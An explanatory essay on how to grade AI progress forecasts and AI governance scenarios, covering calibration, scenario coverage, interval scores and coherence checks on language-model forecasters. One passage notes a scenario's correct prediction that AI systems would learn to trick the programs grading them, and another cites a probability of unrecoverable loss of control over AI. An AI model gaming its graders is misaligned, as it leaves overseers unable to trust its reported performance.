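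Adding probabilities to predictions takes little work. On Planned Obsolescence, Cotra listed five things that AI would probably be able to do by the end of 2026 and five that it probably wouldn't. She was about 80% sure of each, so she expected to get about four right in each group. One group is weak evidence of calibration, because even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would get three or fewer right 26% of the time if the five predictions were independent. Several years of such lists would start to show whether she was well calibrated. They couldn't test her 0.5% chance of an unrecoverable loss of control over AI, because that would take centuries of similar years.

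### Evidence that AI forecasters err together

On AI, participants in the 2022 tournament were wrong in the same direction. The Forecasting Research Institute reports the probabilities they gave to four results that AI systems went on to achieve:

| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
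| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The strength of this evidence against the superforecasters depends on how closely the four results are related. If they were independent, their probabilities would multiply to about 1 in 32,000. But all four depended on how quickly language models improved, so one success made the others more likely. The chance of all four can't be higher than the chance of the least likely one, which was 2.3%, or about 1 in 43. The superforecasters look too sceptical either way, but the evidence is over 700 times stronger with the first figure than with the second.

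The participants were too optimistic about green technology, so they weren't sceptical about technology in general. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Prieto found errors in both directions within AI. In 69 resolved questions from a later Metaculus tournament, forecasters underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. The pooled forecasts showed no bias, so a grader who looked only at the total would have missed both errors.

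*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped* (Todd, 2026), the most recent comparison, covers 18 months of rapid progress. It found that nearly every group had expected AI to advance too slowly. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off, and AI experts were somewhat better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, but reading their "six months" as 6 to 18 months would have given good forecasts. The largest error concerned mathematics. In December 2024, the median forecast from over 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve a problem like those on the Millennium Prize list in about 2054, but OpenAI published an AI's solution to one of them in September 2026.

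Todd's own forecasts show how a single assumption can make several forecasts wrong. In 2025 Todd predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a coding benchmark. AI had already scored 40% and 53% by the end of 2025. Progress had sped up in 2024, and because Todd was unsure whether the faster trend would last, many of the forecasts fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. Other forecasters who hedged in the same way would have made the same two mistakes, so averaging their answers would not have removed the error.

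Todd's finding that forecasters underestimated AI progress holds for most groups, but not for every group or measure. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports on AI Digest's 2025 survey of 421 people, mostly junior AI professionals who expected human-level AI soon. Their median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They were also very close on a test of machine-learning research, too low on two benchmarks and too high on one. Cotra, who came third, overestimated almost every benchmark. The group as a whole greatly underestimated revenue, expecting the leading companies to reach $16 billion a year on an annualised basis, when they reached $30.4 billion.

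Good short-term scores provide little evidence about the larger scenarios. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with people's views on existential risk. In the 2025 survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Kokotajlo's good result, 41st of 413, doesn't show that superintelligence will arrive on AI 2027's schedule. Smaller forecasts can test the weight given to a scenario only where the scenarios disagree about the near future, and the most important disagreements are often about what comes later.

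### Whether governance forecasts err the same way

Policy questions with published probabilities and known outcomes are scarcer than benchmark questions. The table scores a few of them.

| Question | Forecast | Date of forecast | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New, broad US export controls on AI take effect in May–December 2025 | 56% | July 2025 | No | 0.314 |
| The same | 5% | At closing | No | 0.003 |
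| The US enacts a law that substantively regulates AI before 2026 | 1% | June 2025 | No | 0.0001 |
| OpenAI raises its cybersecurity risk level in 2025 | 60% | Around the start of 2025 | Yes | 0.160 |
| OpenAI raises its chemical, biological and nuclear risk level in 2025 | 30% | Around the start of 2025 | Yes | 0.490 |
| OpenAI raises its model-autonomy risk level in 2025 | 65% | Around the start of 2025 | Yes | 0.123 |

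The export-control forecasts show how much the forecast date matters. In RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the United States implement new or expanded export controls*, the crowd closed at 5%, which looks excellent. But its forecast was about 55% in May, by the RAND Forecasting Initiative's figures, and about 56% at the end of July, as calculated from RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions*. The crowd had reason to expect action, because the Trump administration dropped the previous government's export rule in May 2025 and promised a replacement, as RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the United States government implement new or expanded export controls* (2025) explains. The forecast fell as the year ran out without a replacement. A simulator that issued its forecasts in the spring should be compared with the crowd's spring forecast, made when the outcome was still hard to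 predict.

The crowd was right about the federal law from early on, but that question was easier because Congress rarely passes major laws on a new subject within months. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates* did not count a bill against AI-generated intimate images as regulation of AI systems, although both houses had passed it. Under a looser criterion, a forecast of 1% might have been badly wrong.

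The Metaculus community's final forecasts on European questions are less impressive than they look, because the EU AI Act was nearly finished when they were made. The community's last forecast was 99% for Beck, Aldred and Morrison (2023), *Will the EU AI Act implement regulations on foundation models?*, and the answer was yes. Its last estimate for Schoenegger (2021), *When will the EU pass the AI Act?*, was 30 May 2024, nine days after the real date. The forecasts from 2021, when the second question opened, would be a much better test.

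The three questions about OpenAI's own safety rules come from AI Digest's survey. Their mean Brier score is 0.258, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. The miss on chemical and biological risks was probably a technical error, because the forecasters underestimated how much AI could help non-experts. A fourth question, on persuasion, had no valid answer because OpenAI removed that category from its rules in April 2025. Governance forecasts have this problem more often than benchmark forecasts do, because the institutions they cover can rewrite the rules that define the answer.

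In several of these cases, forecasters expected governments and the public to react to AI more than they did. The crowd expected export controls that never came, and the people in AI Digest's survey expected 2% of Americans to call technology the country's most important problem, when the figure was about 0.6%. AI 2027 had China centralising its AI industry sooner than it has. But the Pentagon moved against Anthropic earlier than in the loosely similar passage in AI 2027. These few cases show only that forecasters have underestimated the pace of AI's technical progress more consistently than the pace of political responses to it. Moving every date in a governance scenario earlier to correct for the technical error could therefore make its political forecasts worse.

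The State of AI Report says it predicts technology and companies better than it predicts dealmakers and governments, but its figures only partly support this. With half credit for partial hits, its policy predictions from 2018 to 2024 scored 67%, slightly above its research predictions at 63%. Its geopolitical predictions scored 38%, but there were only four of them. The report also predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip firms would become an explicit part of the US–China trade war within twelve months. It graded this as a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of American export controls.

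Existing data allow a larger test. The RAND Forecasting Initiative has closed, but its archive preserves 298 scored questions and shows how the crowd's forecast for each changed over time. A researcher could pick out the questions about AI policy, take the forecasts from a fixed point, such as six months before each question closed, and draw a reliability diagram. More outcomes will follow. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel for the probability that a major government will restrict the release of an AI model. One outcome will not show whether the panel is calibrated, but it will add to the very few available for testing.

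## Coverage: whether the scenarios included what happened

Scenarios without probabilities, such as the five futures from the Government Office for Science, can't be given a Brier score, but a grader can still check their coverage. For a set of narrative scenarios, the grader checks whether any of them matched, or came close to, the combination of conditions that occurred. For numerical model runs, the grader counts how often outcomes fall inside the stated intervals, and 90% intervals should contain about 90% of outcomes.

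### Intervals, paths and ranges

Getting a whole path right is much harder than getting one date right. Suppose a model gives a 90% interval for AI investment in each of the next ten years. If misses in different years were independent, the real path would stay inside all ten intervals with probability 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. In practice, one surprisingly high year tends to follow another, so the probability will usually be between 35% and 90%. A band meant to contain the whole path 90% of the time therefore has to be wider at every date. With ten independent dates, each would need a 99% interval, which is about 1.6 times as wide as a 90% interval if the errors follow a bell curve.

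Yearly 90% intervals should miss about one year in ten, so a real path that leaves the band once in ten years is no evidence against the model. The real path may also stay inside the band every year and still resemble none of the runs, for example by jumping from one edge to the other when every run was smooth.

If a model makes many forecasts, a *rank histogram* shows whether its ensemble has the right spread. For each forecast, the grader sorts the *m* runs by value and notes which of the *m* + 1 possible positions the outcome falls in, from below all the runs to above all of them. If the runs and the outcome were random draws from the same source, every position would be equally likely, and the histogram's bars would be about level after many forecasts. Tall bars at both ends mean that the ensemble is too narrow, a hump in the middle means that it is too wide, and a slope means that the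 runs are mostly too high or too low. Level bars don't prove that the ensemble is good, because one that is too narrow on some questions and too wide on others can also produce them.

Two of the *m* + 1 positions lie outside the range of the runs, so reality should fall outside that range with probability 2/(*m* + 1). That probability is one third for five runs and 10% for 19.

The one-third figure doesn't apply to five scenarios that a team picked by hand. Teams choose scenarios for contrast, which puts more of them near the extremes than random draws would, so the actual outcome should fall outside their range less often. But the same people wrote all five with the same information, so a development that none of them thought of will be missing from all five. The figure also applies to only one quantity. If five random runs each described five independent quantities, all five outcomes would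 fall within the runs' ranges only (2/3)⁵, or 13%, of the time.

Anyone can get perfect coverage by giving absurdly wide intervals. The *interval score* prevents this by charging for width as well as for misses. For an interval from *l* to *u* that should contain the outcome with probability 1 − *α*, the score is

(*u* − *l*) + (2/*α*) × (distance by which the outcome missed the interval)

The distance is zero if the outcome falls inside the interval, and lower scores are better. For a 90% interval, each unit of distance adds 20 points to the score.

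Eli Lifland's December 2025 forecast for the full automation of coding shows what width costs. Its 80% interval ran from mid-2027 to 2085, so it will score at least 57.5 whatever happens. A rival interval of 2028 to 2036 would score 8 if it was right. Each year of error costs 10 points at the 80% level, so the rival could miss by almost five years and still do better. (Scoring the logarithm of the waiting time would be kinder to Lifland's long tail, so graders should choose the unit in advance.)

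### From 32 combinations to five

The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) is the first version of the British set. The office developed it in 2023, in time for that November's AI Safety Summit, with help from over 70 experts. It grouped 27 smaller uncertainties into five large ones: capability, access, safety, use and global cooperation. Taking only the two extremes of each gives 32 combinations. The team checked each extreme against every other and removed the combinations that seemed especially implausible or incoherent, which left 13. Experts then voted, and the office kept the five that it judged "sufficiently diverse and interesting", so it dropped the other eight for reasons that had little to do with likelihood.

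The office scored the finished scenarios from 1 to 5 on each axis. The last column of the table shows roughly where late 2026 falls on the same axes.

| Axis | Unpredictable Advanced AI | AI Disrupts the Workforce | AI "Wild West" | Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | AI Disappoints | *Late 2026 (estimate)* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 5 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 1 | *4* |
| Access | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 | *3* |
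| Safety | 1 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 4 | *2* |
| Use | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 2 | *3* |
| Cooperation | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | *2* |

The top of the capability axis is an early form of human-level AI that sets its own goals, improves itself and acts in the physical world without human input. AI now works alone for many hours and has solved a Millennium Prize problem, but robots are well behind, so a rating of 4 seems right.

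Most of the evidence for the other placements comes from the Government Office for Science's own 2026 report. On access, a handful of companies make the leading models and keep them closed, but freely downloadable models match them about three months later. On safety, the office knows of no method that reliably makes AI act as its operators intend. On use, ChatGPT had around 800 million weekly users by late 2025, but only about one in four British firms used AI in 2026, and fewer than a third of employees in those firms did. On cooperation, governments have signed joint declarations but increasingly compete for control of chips, talent and infrastructure. Another grader could reasonably score any of these one point higher or lower.

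None of the five scenarios is within one point of late 2026 on every axis. Wild West comes closest, matching on safety, use and cooperation, but it is one point too low on capability and two points off on access. All five scenarios score access at either 1 or 5. The office had treated open and controlled AI as opposites, but in the real world the most capable models are closed and open models are close behind. Wild West would count as a near match if a grader gave access a 4, but no scenario would at 2 or 3.

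These scenarios describe 2030, so most of them could still come closer to what happens, since AI use, safety and cooperation can each increase or decrease before then. AI Disappoints is the exception, because AI has already far exceeded the abilities it describes and is very unlikely to lose them.

Late 2026 has high capability, low safety and low cooperation. The office's 2023 set includes this combination with open access and low use, as Unpredictable Advanced AI, but not with controlled access. Both scenarios in which a few companies control highly capable AI have good safety, at 4 and 5.

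The report's methodology chapter doesn't list the 13 combinations that passed the consistency check, so an outsider can't tell whether this one failed the check or lost the vote. If it failed the check, the team was wrong about which developments can occur together, whereas experts who voted it down may have thought it entirely possible but less interesting than the others.

Other futures were missing because the office wanted scenarios that would put pressure on policy and deliberately left out any that were largely benign. The highest cooperation score in the set is 3, so if governments had agreed on strong common rules by 2030, no scenario would have covered that outcome.

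The scenarios cover only a small share of the possible combinations of scores, although they seem to cover nearly everything when each axis is checked separately. Their scores on capability, access and safety span the full scale from 1 to 5, so no outcome could fall outside the range on those axes. But five grades on five axes allow 3,125 combinations, and only 430 of them (14%) are within one point of some scenario on every axis.

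### What the 2026 revision changed

The June 2026 edition fills the most important gap by including powerful, closely held and unsafe AI as one of its five futures. Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge became Take-Off, which also absorbed Unpredictable Advanced AI. The office lowered the scenario's safety score from 4 to 1 and its cooperation score from 2 to 1, and gave it a 2 for access. The office calls all five futures internally coherent, so if it rejected this combination as incoherent in 2023, it has since changed its view.

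Augmented Growth, a new and much more hopeful scenario, scores 5 for both security (the new name for safety) and cooperation. It and Slow Burn both score 3 for access, so the middle of that axis is no longer empty. The office also made job losses a sixth uncertainty, because how widely people use AI and how many jobs it replaces are separate questions.

Scores from the two editions aren't directly comparable. Wild West became Open Frontier, and its capability score fell from 3 to 1, but a 1 now means AI well beyond the level of 2026. Graders also have to watch for errors. For example, Slow Burn's access score is 3 in its own chapter but 2 in the annex that lists the changes.

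To explain why it needed a new edition, the office cites the doubling of capital spending by the largest technology firms between 2023 and 2025, the rise of Chinese downloadable models after DeepSeek's release in January 2025, and the US government's shift from safety towards growth. It also cites METR figures showing that the length of software task AI completes about half the time rose from roughly 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. That is a 180-fold increase, or a doubling about every three months. Elsewhere, the office's report gives the doubling time as seven months, a rate at which 4 minutes would have grown to only about 39 minutes over the same period. Two of its scenarios assume that progress continues, and the two rates would produce very different AI capabilities by 2030.

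The new set also has gaps. The office concedes that highly capable AI could coexist with low adoption if laws, habits or lack of access hold organisations back. But the three scenarios that score 3 or more for capability all score 4 or 5 for adoption, so the set leaves out that combination. This may be the most important omission, given how few British firms used AI in early 2026.

Users can narrow a set further. When the Department of Health and Social Care adapted the scenarios, it assumed high capability and used only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. Its plans therefore cover fewer futures than the published set, though it may well have been right to drop the two slow ones.

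### Two slow futures that events overtook

The low end of a set of scenarios can usually be tested first, because AI can exceed a ceiling years before the scenario's final date.

*The future of AI*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, has five scenarios with two endings each. In Plateau, the scenario with the least AI progress, developers hit a "data wall" as they use up the good text on the internet, and investors lose interest. By late 2026 progress has flattened further, and nobody can keep training larger models. Even in this scenario, the largest public models of mid-2026 took well over 10²⁷ operations to train, because companies had paid for the data centres before the downturn.

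In Plateau, enormous training runs give disappointing results. Nearly the opposite has happened at one leading company at least, Anthropic, which got much better results from smaller runs. METR's researchers found AI there improving about twice as fast as before, and most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Investment also didn't dry up when it does in Plateau. The British office reports that outside funding for AI companies grew by more than 200% in 2025. Plateau also has a European company almost matching the American and Chinese leaders by the end of that year, but none did.

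Plateau was right that coding agents would become routine in software teams and that AI systems would learn to trick the programs that grade them. But these details would fit a fast future equally well, so they aren't evidence for Plateau's slow one. In one of its endings, a huge training run in 2027 revives progress. That ending doesn't match events so far either, because the revival comes only after a slump that hasn't happened.

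Some of the set's gaps come from how it was built. The Centre for Future Generations started with nine yes-or-no conditions, such as whether AI speeds up AI research at least threefold and whether a powerful model is freely downloadable. Nine conditions allow 512 combinations. The team then looked for pairs and triplets of answers to discard. Discarding one pair removes 128 combinations, a quarter of the total, so each judgement had a large effect.

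The team left out some futures because it judged them less useful to explore. It excluded those in which powerful downloadable models exist without large-scale misuse, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more to policymakers. It also set aside futures in which research does not speed up threefold and there is no reliable method for aligning AI with its developers' goals, because alignment matters less while AI is weaker. That combination describes late 2026 fairly well. METR's central estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic was twofold, and nobody has a reliable alignment method. The Centre's choice is defensible for scenarios that look towards the end of the decade, but it makes them less helpful for the years before.

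Discarding a pair can also be a prediction. The team considered an all-out US–China race unrealistic unless AI had already sped up research threefold. One example of such a race would be both governments launching projects worth over $10 billion to outpace each other. If they launch them before AI has sped up research that much, a combination the team ruled out will have occurred.

*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) presents four scenarios written for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. In the scenario called Progress Stalls, AI levels off soon after 2025, and in mid-2030 it can complete software tasks that take people about 4 hours half the time. The paper used evidence up to October 2025 and came out in February 2026, when AI had reached 12 hours by the British office's figure.

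The three other scenarios can be checked against the same trend. For each, the OECD team assumed that the first doubling in task length takes seven months. In Progress Continues, the doubling time stays the same. In Progress Slows, each doubling takes 30% longer than the one before, and in Progress Accelerates it takes 10% less. If each doubling takes *r* times as long as the previous one, *n* doublings take 7(*r*ⁿ − 1)/(*r* − 1) months.

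The table applies these rules to the 80% time horizon, starting from the paper's figure of 26 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025.

| Scenario | December 2026 | Mid-2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Progress Stalls (levels off at double the starting value) | 0.9 hours | 0.9 hours |
| Progress Slows | 1.7 hours | 12 hours |
| Progress Continues | 2.1 hours | 135 hours |
| Progress Accelerates | 2.4 hours | Over 40,000 hours |
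| *Estimate for late 2026* | *30–40 hours* | |

The scenarios' range for 2030 is so wide that almost any outcome would fall within it. Their range for December 2026 is only 0.9 to 2.4 hours, and the best estimate of the actual value is at least twelve times the upper limit. AI has already passed the level that the Progress Slows scenario reaches in 2030. Because the scenarios' curves start from the same point and take years to separate, a set that covers almost every outcome at its final date can still miss the actual path almost immediately.

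Some of the gap may come from measurement, because the figure of 30–40 hours is an indirect estimate and METR has changed its set of tasks since GPT-5. But on METR's own chart, the 80% horizon was 4 hours in early 2026, when Progress Accelerates was still at about one hour. Hobbs and colleagues call their curves illustrative and the 10% figure relatively arbitrary. They mention a version in which each doubling takes 30% less time than the last, but that would give only about 4 hours for December 2026.

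Progress Stalls no longer describes AI in general, though all the evidence above concerns software. The OECD scenarios also cover robots, vision and social skills, where AI is less advanced, and a driverless car that needs help every few hours would still fit Progress Stalls.

The British office's new low end for AI capability in 2030 may soon be out of date. At that level, AI supports scientific discovery but can't make breakthroughs by itself. Three months after the scenarios came out, OpenAI published its AI's solution to a Millennium Prize problem, so in mathematics, at least, AI in 2026 is already ahead of Slow Burn's AI in 2030.

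### Longer records from climate and energy

Climate researchers have checked their scenarios over a much longer period. Pedersen and colleagues (2021) compared the four series of scenarios behind the IPCC's reports, the oldest from 1990, with actual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels and industry up to 2018. Global emissions stayed close to the medium scenarios in every series, so coverage was good.

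The scenarios were less accurate about groups of countries, and about renewable and nuclear energy, than about total global emissions. Emissions in developing countries followed the scenarios of rapid growth or regional competition, while those in rich countries were closer to the scenarios in which the world turns to sustainability. No single scenario was right about both groups, although the middle ones were right about the global total. Similarly, an AI governance scenario could predict the right number of new laws but in the wrong countries.

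Emissions are also far easier to cover than AI progress. A scenario with flat emissions and one with growth of 3% a year differ by only 34% after a decade. If AI time horizons double every seven months in one scenario and every three months in another, the two differ almost fivefold after one year. The climate record therefore shows that medium scenarios can stay accurate for decades when the quantity changes slowly, but it is weak evidence that AI scenarios will do the same.

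Energy forecasters have tested an alternative to scenario ranges. The US Energy Information Administration publishes yearly projections of prices, production and demand, along with scenarios for higher or lower prices or growth. Some past projections had been wrong by several hundred percent. *Empirical prediction intervals improve energy forecasting* (Kaack, Apt and colleagues, 2017) used the errors of earlier projections to estimate the uncertainty of later ones. For example, if projections five years ahead had typically missed by 20%, the next five-year projection would get a spread based on that error.

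Kaack and colleagues then tested this on years they had not used to estimate the errors. Their score, like the interval score, rewards a forecast for being both narrow and right, but it applies to a whole probability distribution. By this score, a simple bell curve fitted to past errors described the uncertainty better than the high and low scenarios the agency's modellers had chosen. Kaack and colleagues then published uncertainty ranges for 18 quantities in the agency's 2016 projections.

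AI governance has too few past forecast errors to use this method properly. The formula for random runs applies here too. If past and future errors come from the same distribution, the next error will fall outside the range of *n* earlier ones with probability 2/(*n* + 1), so a forecaster who wants a 90% interval from that range needs 19 independent errors. The British office has published two editions, and neither reaches its target date before 2030. The method could already work for numerical forecasts of benchmarks and revenue, which have a longer record. With it, the OECD team would at least have seen that earlier forecasts had mostly been too low.

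### When a set excludes almost nothing

Hobbs and colleagues conclude that the evidence can't rule out any of their scenarios for 2030, which range from a plateau at about the 2025 level to AI that broadly surpasses people. They may have been right about the evidence they had. But a set that allowed every score on every axis would have perfect coverage and require no expertise. If their set includes almost every possible 2030, the fact that it covers what happens won't be evidence of their skill.

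A hit should therefore count for more when the set of scenarios allowed fewer outcomes. Before the dates the scenarios describe, graders can ask a few outsiders for ten plausible outcomes that none of the scenarios covers. If the outsiders can't think of any, the set is a reminder of how much is uncertain. That has some value to a department that had been planning for only one future, but it can't help the department decide which of its plans to change.

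A miss is informative even when the set of scenarios is wide. The OECD scenarios ran from stagnation to superintelligence, yet within months it was clear that progress on software had been faster than in any of the four. Anyone who publishes a wide set for 2030 could make such checks easy by including the range that the scenarios imply for each year before then.

Progress could still stall, and the OECD team notes that AI might advance quickly until 2027 and then level off. AI would then be doing week-long software projects, rather than the hour-long tasks it does in Progress Stalls. A department that still uses the original version is testing its policies against AI that is less capable than today's, so the scenario needs to start from the present level.

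## Whether the probabilities fit together

Graders can find contradictions between a simulation's probabilities on the day it comes out, but they have to wait for events to measure its calibration or coverage.

### Checks that need no outcomes

Four rules catch most contradictions in a set of governance forecasts.

| Rule | Invented forecast that breaks it |
|---|---|
| The weights of scenarios that exclude one another and cover everything add up to 1 | Licensing 0.3, Patchwork 0.5, Hands-off 0.4, or 1.2 in total |
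| An event is at least as likely by a later date as by an earlier one | A federal AI liability law: 35% by the end of 2027, 30% by the end of 2028 |
| Two events together are no likelier than either one alone | The US and China sign an AI treaty: 10%. They sign one and agree on joint inspections: 12% |
| Forecasts made within each scenario, multiplied by the weights, add up to the overall forecast | A national approval law: 23.6% from the three scenarios, 40% in the simulator's summary |

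Even when scenarios have no weights, the last rule still requires the overall forecast to lie between the lowest and highest scenario forecasts, as long as the scenarios cover every possibility. If the law has a 5% chance in one scenario and a 30% chance in the other, no pair of weights can produce an overall forecast of 40%.

A Monte Carlo model that gets all its probabilities by counting the same set of runs always passes these checks, because shares of runs obey the rules automatically. Contradictions can appear when people or language models state probabilities one at a time, or when a modeller adjusts some outputs by hand. In January 2026, for example, Eli Lifland put the full automation of coding about 1.5 years later than the AI Futures Project's model did, but put AI that matches top experts at nearly everything about 1.5 years earlier. Lifland's reason was that the model leaves out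 the automation of chip research and of the wider economy. But together the two changes cut three years from the gap between the milestones, so if the model's gap had been only two years, the harder milestone would have come first.

### The price of a contradiction

Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance that Congress passes an AI law this year and a 60% chance that it doesn't, and will bet at those odds. A trader sells the forecaster one ticket for 50 cents that pays $1 if the law passes, and another for 60 cents that pays $1 if it doesn't. The trader collects $1.10 and pays out $1 whatever Congress does. Such a guaranteed profit is called a Dutch book, and the mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that one exists exactly when the probabilities are incoherent.

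*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) used this idea to grade language models before any outcomes were known. Its "arbitrage" measure is the largest profit a trader could guarantee against a dealer who quotes the model's probabilities as prices. Under the dealer's logarithmic payment rule, a trader who moves the price of a claim from *a* to *p* receives log(*p*/*a*) if the claim is true and log((1 − *p*)/(1 − *a*)) if it is false. One of these two amounts is negative, which means the trader loses money in that case.

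Take a claim to which the model gives probability *a*, and its negation, to which the model gives *b*. The trader does best with prices that are themselves coherent, so they move the claim to *p* and the negation to 1 − *p*. Adding up the two payments, the trader receives

log(*p*² / (*a*(1 − *b*))) if the claim is true, and

log((1 − *p*)² / ((1 − *a*)*b*)) if it is false.

Raising *p* increases the first amount and reduces the second, so the guaranteed profit is highest where they are equal. Solving for *p* and substituting it back gives

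guaranteed profit = −2 log(√(*a*(1 − *b*)) + √((1 − *a*)*b*))

If *b* = 1 − *a*, the terms in the bracket add up to 1 and the profit is zero. For probabilities of 50% and 60%, the trader's prices are about 45% and 55%, and the profit is about 0.01. Paleka and colleagues used 0.01 as the threshold for failing a check because models' answers always vary a little. The measure is stricter near certainty. For example, probabilities of 89% and 1% also miss a total of 100% by ten points, but the profit is 0.057.

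The team applied ten such checks. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the better reasoning models of 2024, failed the negation check on more than half of the questions. It also failed 45–47% of the time on a two-branch version of the averaging rule, which requires the forecasts with and without some condition to average to the overall forecast.

The table shows how closely incoherence tracked inaccuracy across models, using the correlation between the arbitrage measure and Brier scores. A 1 would be a perfect correlation. The last row gives the same correlation for the models' error rates on the MMLU exam.

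| Measure | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| A claim and its negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Two events together, from a conditional forecast | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Averaging over a condition | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten checks | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| *Errors on MMLU* | *0.55* | *0.38* |

The combined checks predicted accuracy only slightly better than the exam did, so much of the correlation may reflect that more capable models are both more consistent and more accurate. The averaging check, which is the most relevant to scenarios, barely predicted accuracy. These figures come from a small group of models.

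Paleka and colleagues also tried to remove the contradictions by replacing a model's answers with the trader's prices, sometimes several times. This made the model more consistent on the checks used for the correction, but it did not reliably improve consistency on other checks or the accuracy of the forecasts.

### Later results

Two studies from autumn 2026 found a closer link. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models about the next day's returns on stocks and calculated the profit a trader could guarantee per dollar staked. It ranged from 0.2 cents for the most coherent model to 20 cents for the least. Brier scores varied far less, from 0.197 to 0.216, but the two rankings nearly agreed, with a correlation of 0.91. (Some of the models may have seen the returns in training, which would affect their accuracy scores.)

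They found that asking about two stocks jointly produced more incoherence than asking about each stock separately, and that adding a news headline also increased it. Irrelevant details could raise it tenfold. A governance simulation built from a language model consists largely of linked events and background text, so its probabilities may well be less coherent than the same model's answers to short questions.

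*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested the averaging rule on seven models. Each model read a few records, such as a news source's past accuracy. It then gave, in separate conversations, the overall probability of a claim, the probability of each hidden explanation (for instance, that the source is careless) and the probability of the claim under each explanation. The two best models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, had average gaps of 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points between the overall probability they gave and the one calculated from their other answers. For every model, larger gaps went with larger errors, with rank correlations of 0.40 to 0.62.

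A gap doesn't show which answer is wrong. When Gemini 3.8 Flash had a large gap, its direct answer was usually further from the truth, whereas for Claude Haiku 5.5 the average over explanations was worse. Potash also asked some questions in three wordings. GLM 5.3 had the same average gap as Gemini, but most of GLM's gap came from answers that changed with the wording, and averaging several answers would reduce the gap. Graders should therefore repeat their questions before calling a simulator incoherent.

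Anyone can calculate the answers to Potash's puzzles from the records, unlike the answers to questions about future laws. To forecast within a scenario, a model must also work out what the scenario would change. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute told Astral Codex Ten that an AI forecaster asked to assume fast AI progress gives higher estimates on every AI question without really working out the implications. Those estimates could still pass every check in the table of rules.

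### Why a coherent forecaster can be wrong

The rules restrict how probabilities relate to one another but put few limits on any single probability. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%, and who is perfectly coherent. A forecaster who is certain that Congress will license all AI models by March is also coherent. A forecaster who knows nothing can pass the negation and averaging checks by answering 50% to every question.

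An incoherent forecaster, by contrast, is certain to have made a mistake. Under the Brier score, the forecaster who gave 50% and 60% would have done better with 45% and 55% whatever Congress did. The two squared errors would add up to 0.605 instead of 0.61 if the law passed, and 0.405 instead of 0.41 if it failed. The gain is tiny, and a small contradiction often matters less than a bad estimate. A forecaster who gave 90% and 11% for a law that then passed would be slightly incoherent but far more accurate than one who gave 50% and 50%.

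### The pull of detail

If a story has ten steps and each is 80% likely given the ones before it, the probability of the whole story is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. The story may feel much likelier than that because its steps explain one another.

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated this in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). They described Linda, an outspoken woman who had cared about discrimination as a student. Some 85% of respondents thought she was more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. Another of the experiments rules out the explanation that people read "bank teller" as "bank teller who is not a feminist". It took place at a forecasting conference in 1982 with professional analysts, many of whom used scenarios in their own work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union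 would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance of a Soviet invasion of Poland *and* a break in relations. The average estimate was 0.14% for the break alone and 0.47% for both events together. No analyst saw both versions, so none knowingly broke the rule.

*Expert Political Judgment* (2005), by Philip Tetlock, describes a related problem with whole sets of scenarios. When experts thought in detail about several possible futures for Canada and Japan, each future came to seem more likely, and their probabilities for mutually exclusive futures added up to more than 1. Open-minded experts, who were usually the better forecasters, inflated their probabilities the most, perhaps because they could imagine more ways for things to happen. An organiser who wants weights from the players of an AI exercise should therefore ask for all of them together and require them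 to add up to 1. Asking before the game as well as after it would also help.

Granger Morgan and David Keith applied this psychology to energy planning in *Improving the way we think about projecting future energy use and emissions of carbon dioxide* (2008). They argue that detailed storylines, which planners often use to broaden their view of the future, tend to narrow it. Each detail makes a story seem more probable and makes it harder to think of other ways to reach the same result. Past energy forecasts had been overconfident, but that doesn't show that storylines were the cause, and the psychological evidence came mostly from general studies of judgement.

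Scenario writers can reply that a story represents a class of similar futures. Nobody expects a company called OpenBrain to exist, and a future in which two companies share the lead might still count as the kind of future AI 2027 describes. In the AXRP interview, Lifland accepted that vague claims are more likely to be true, but thought it valuable to work through a specific course of events, even an unlikely one.

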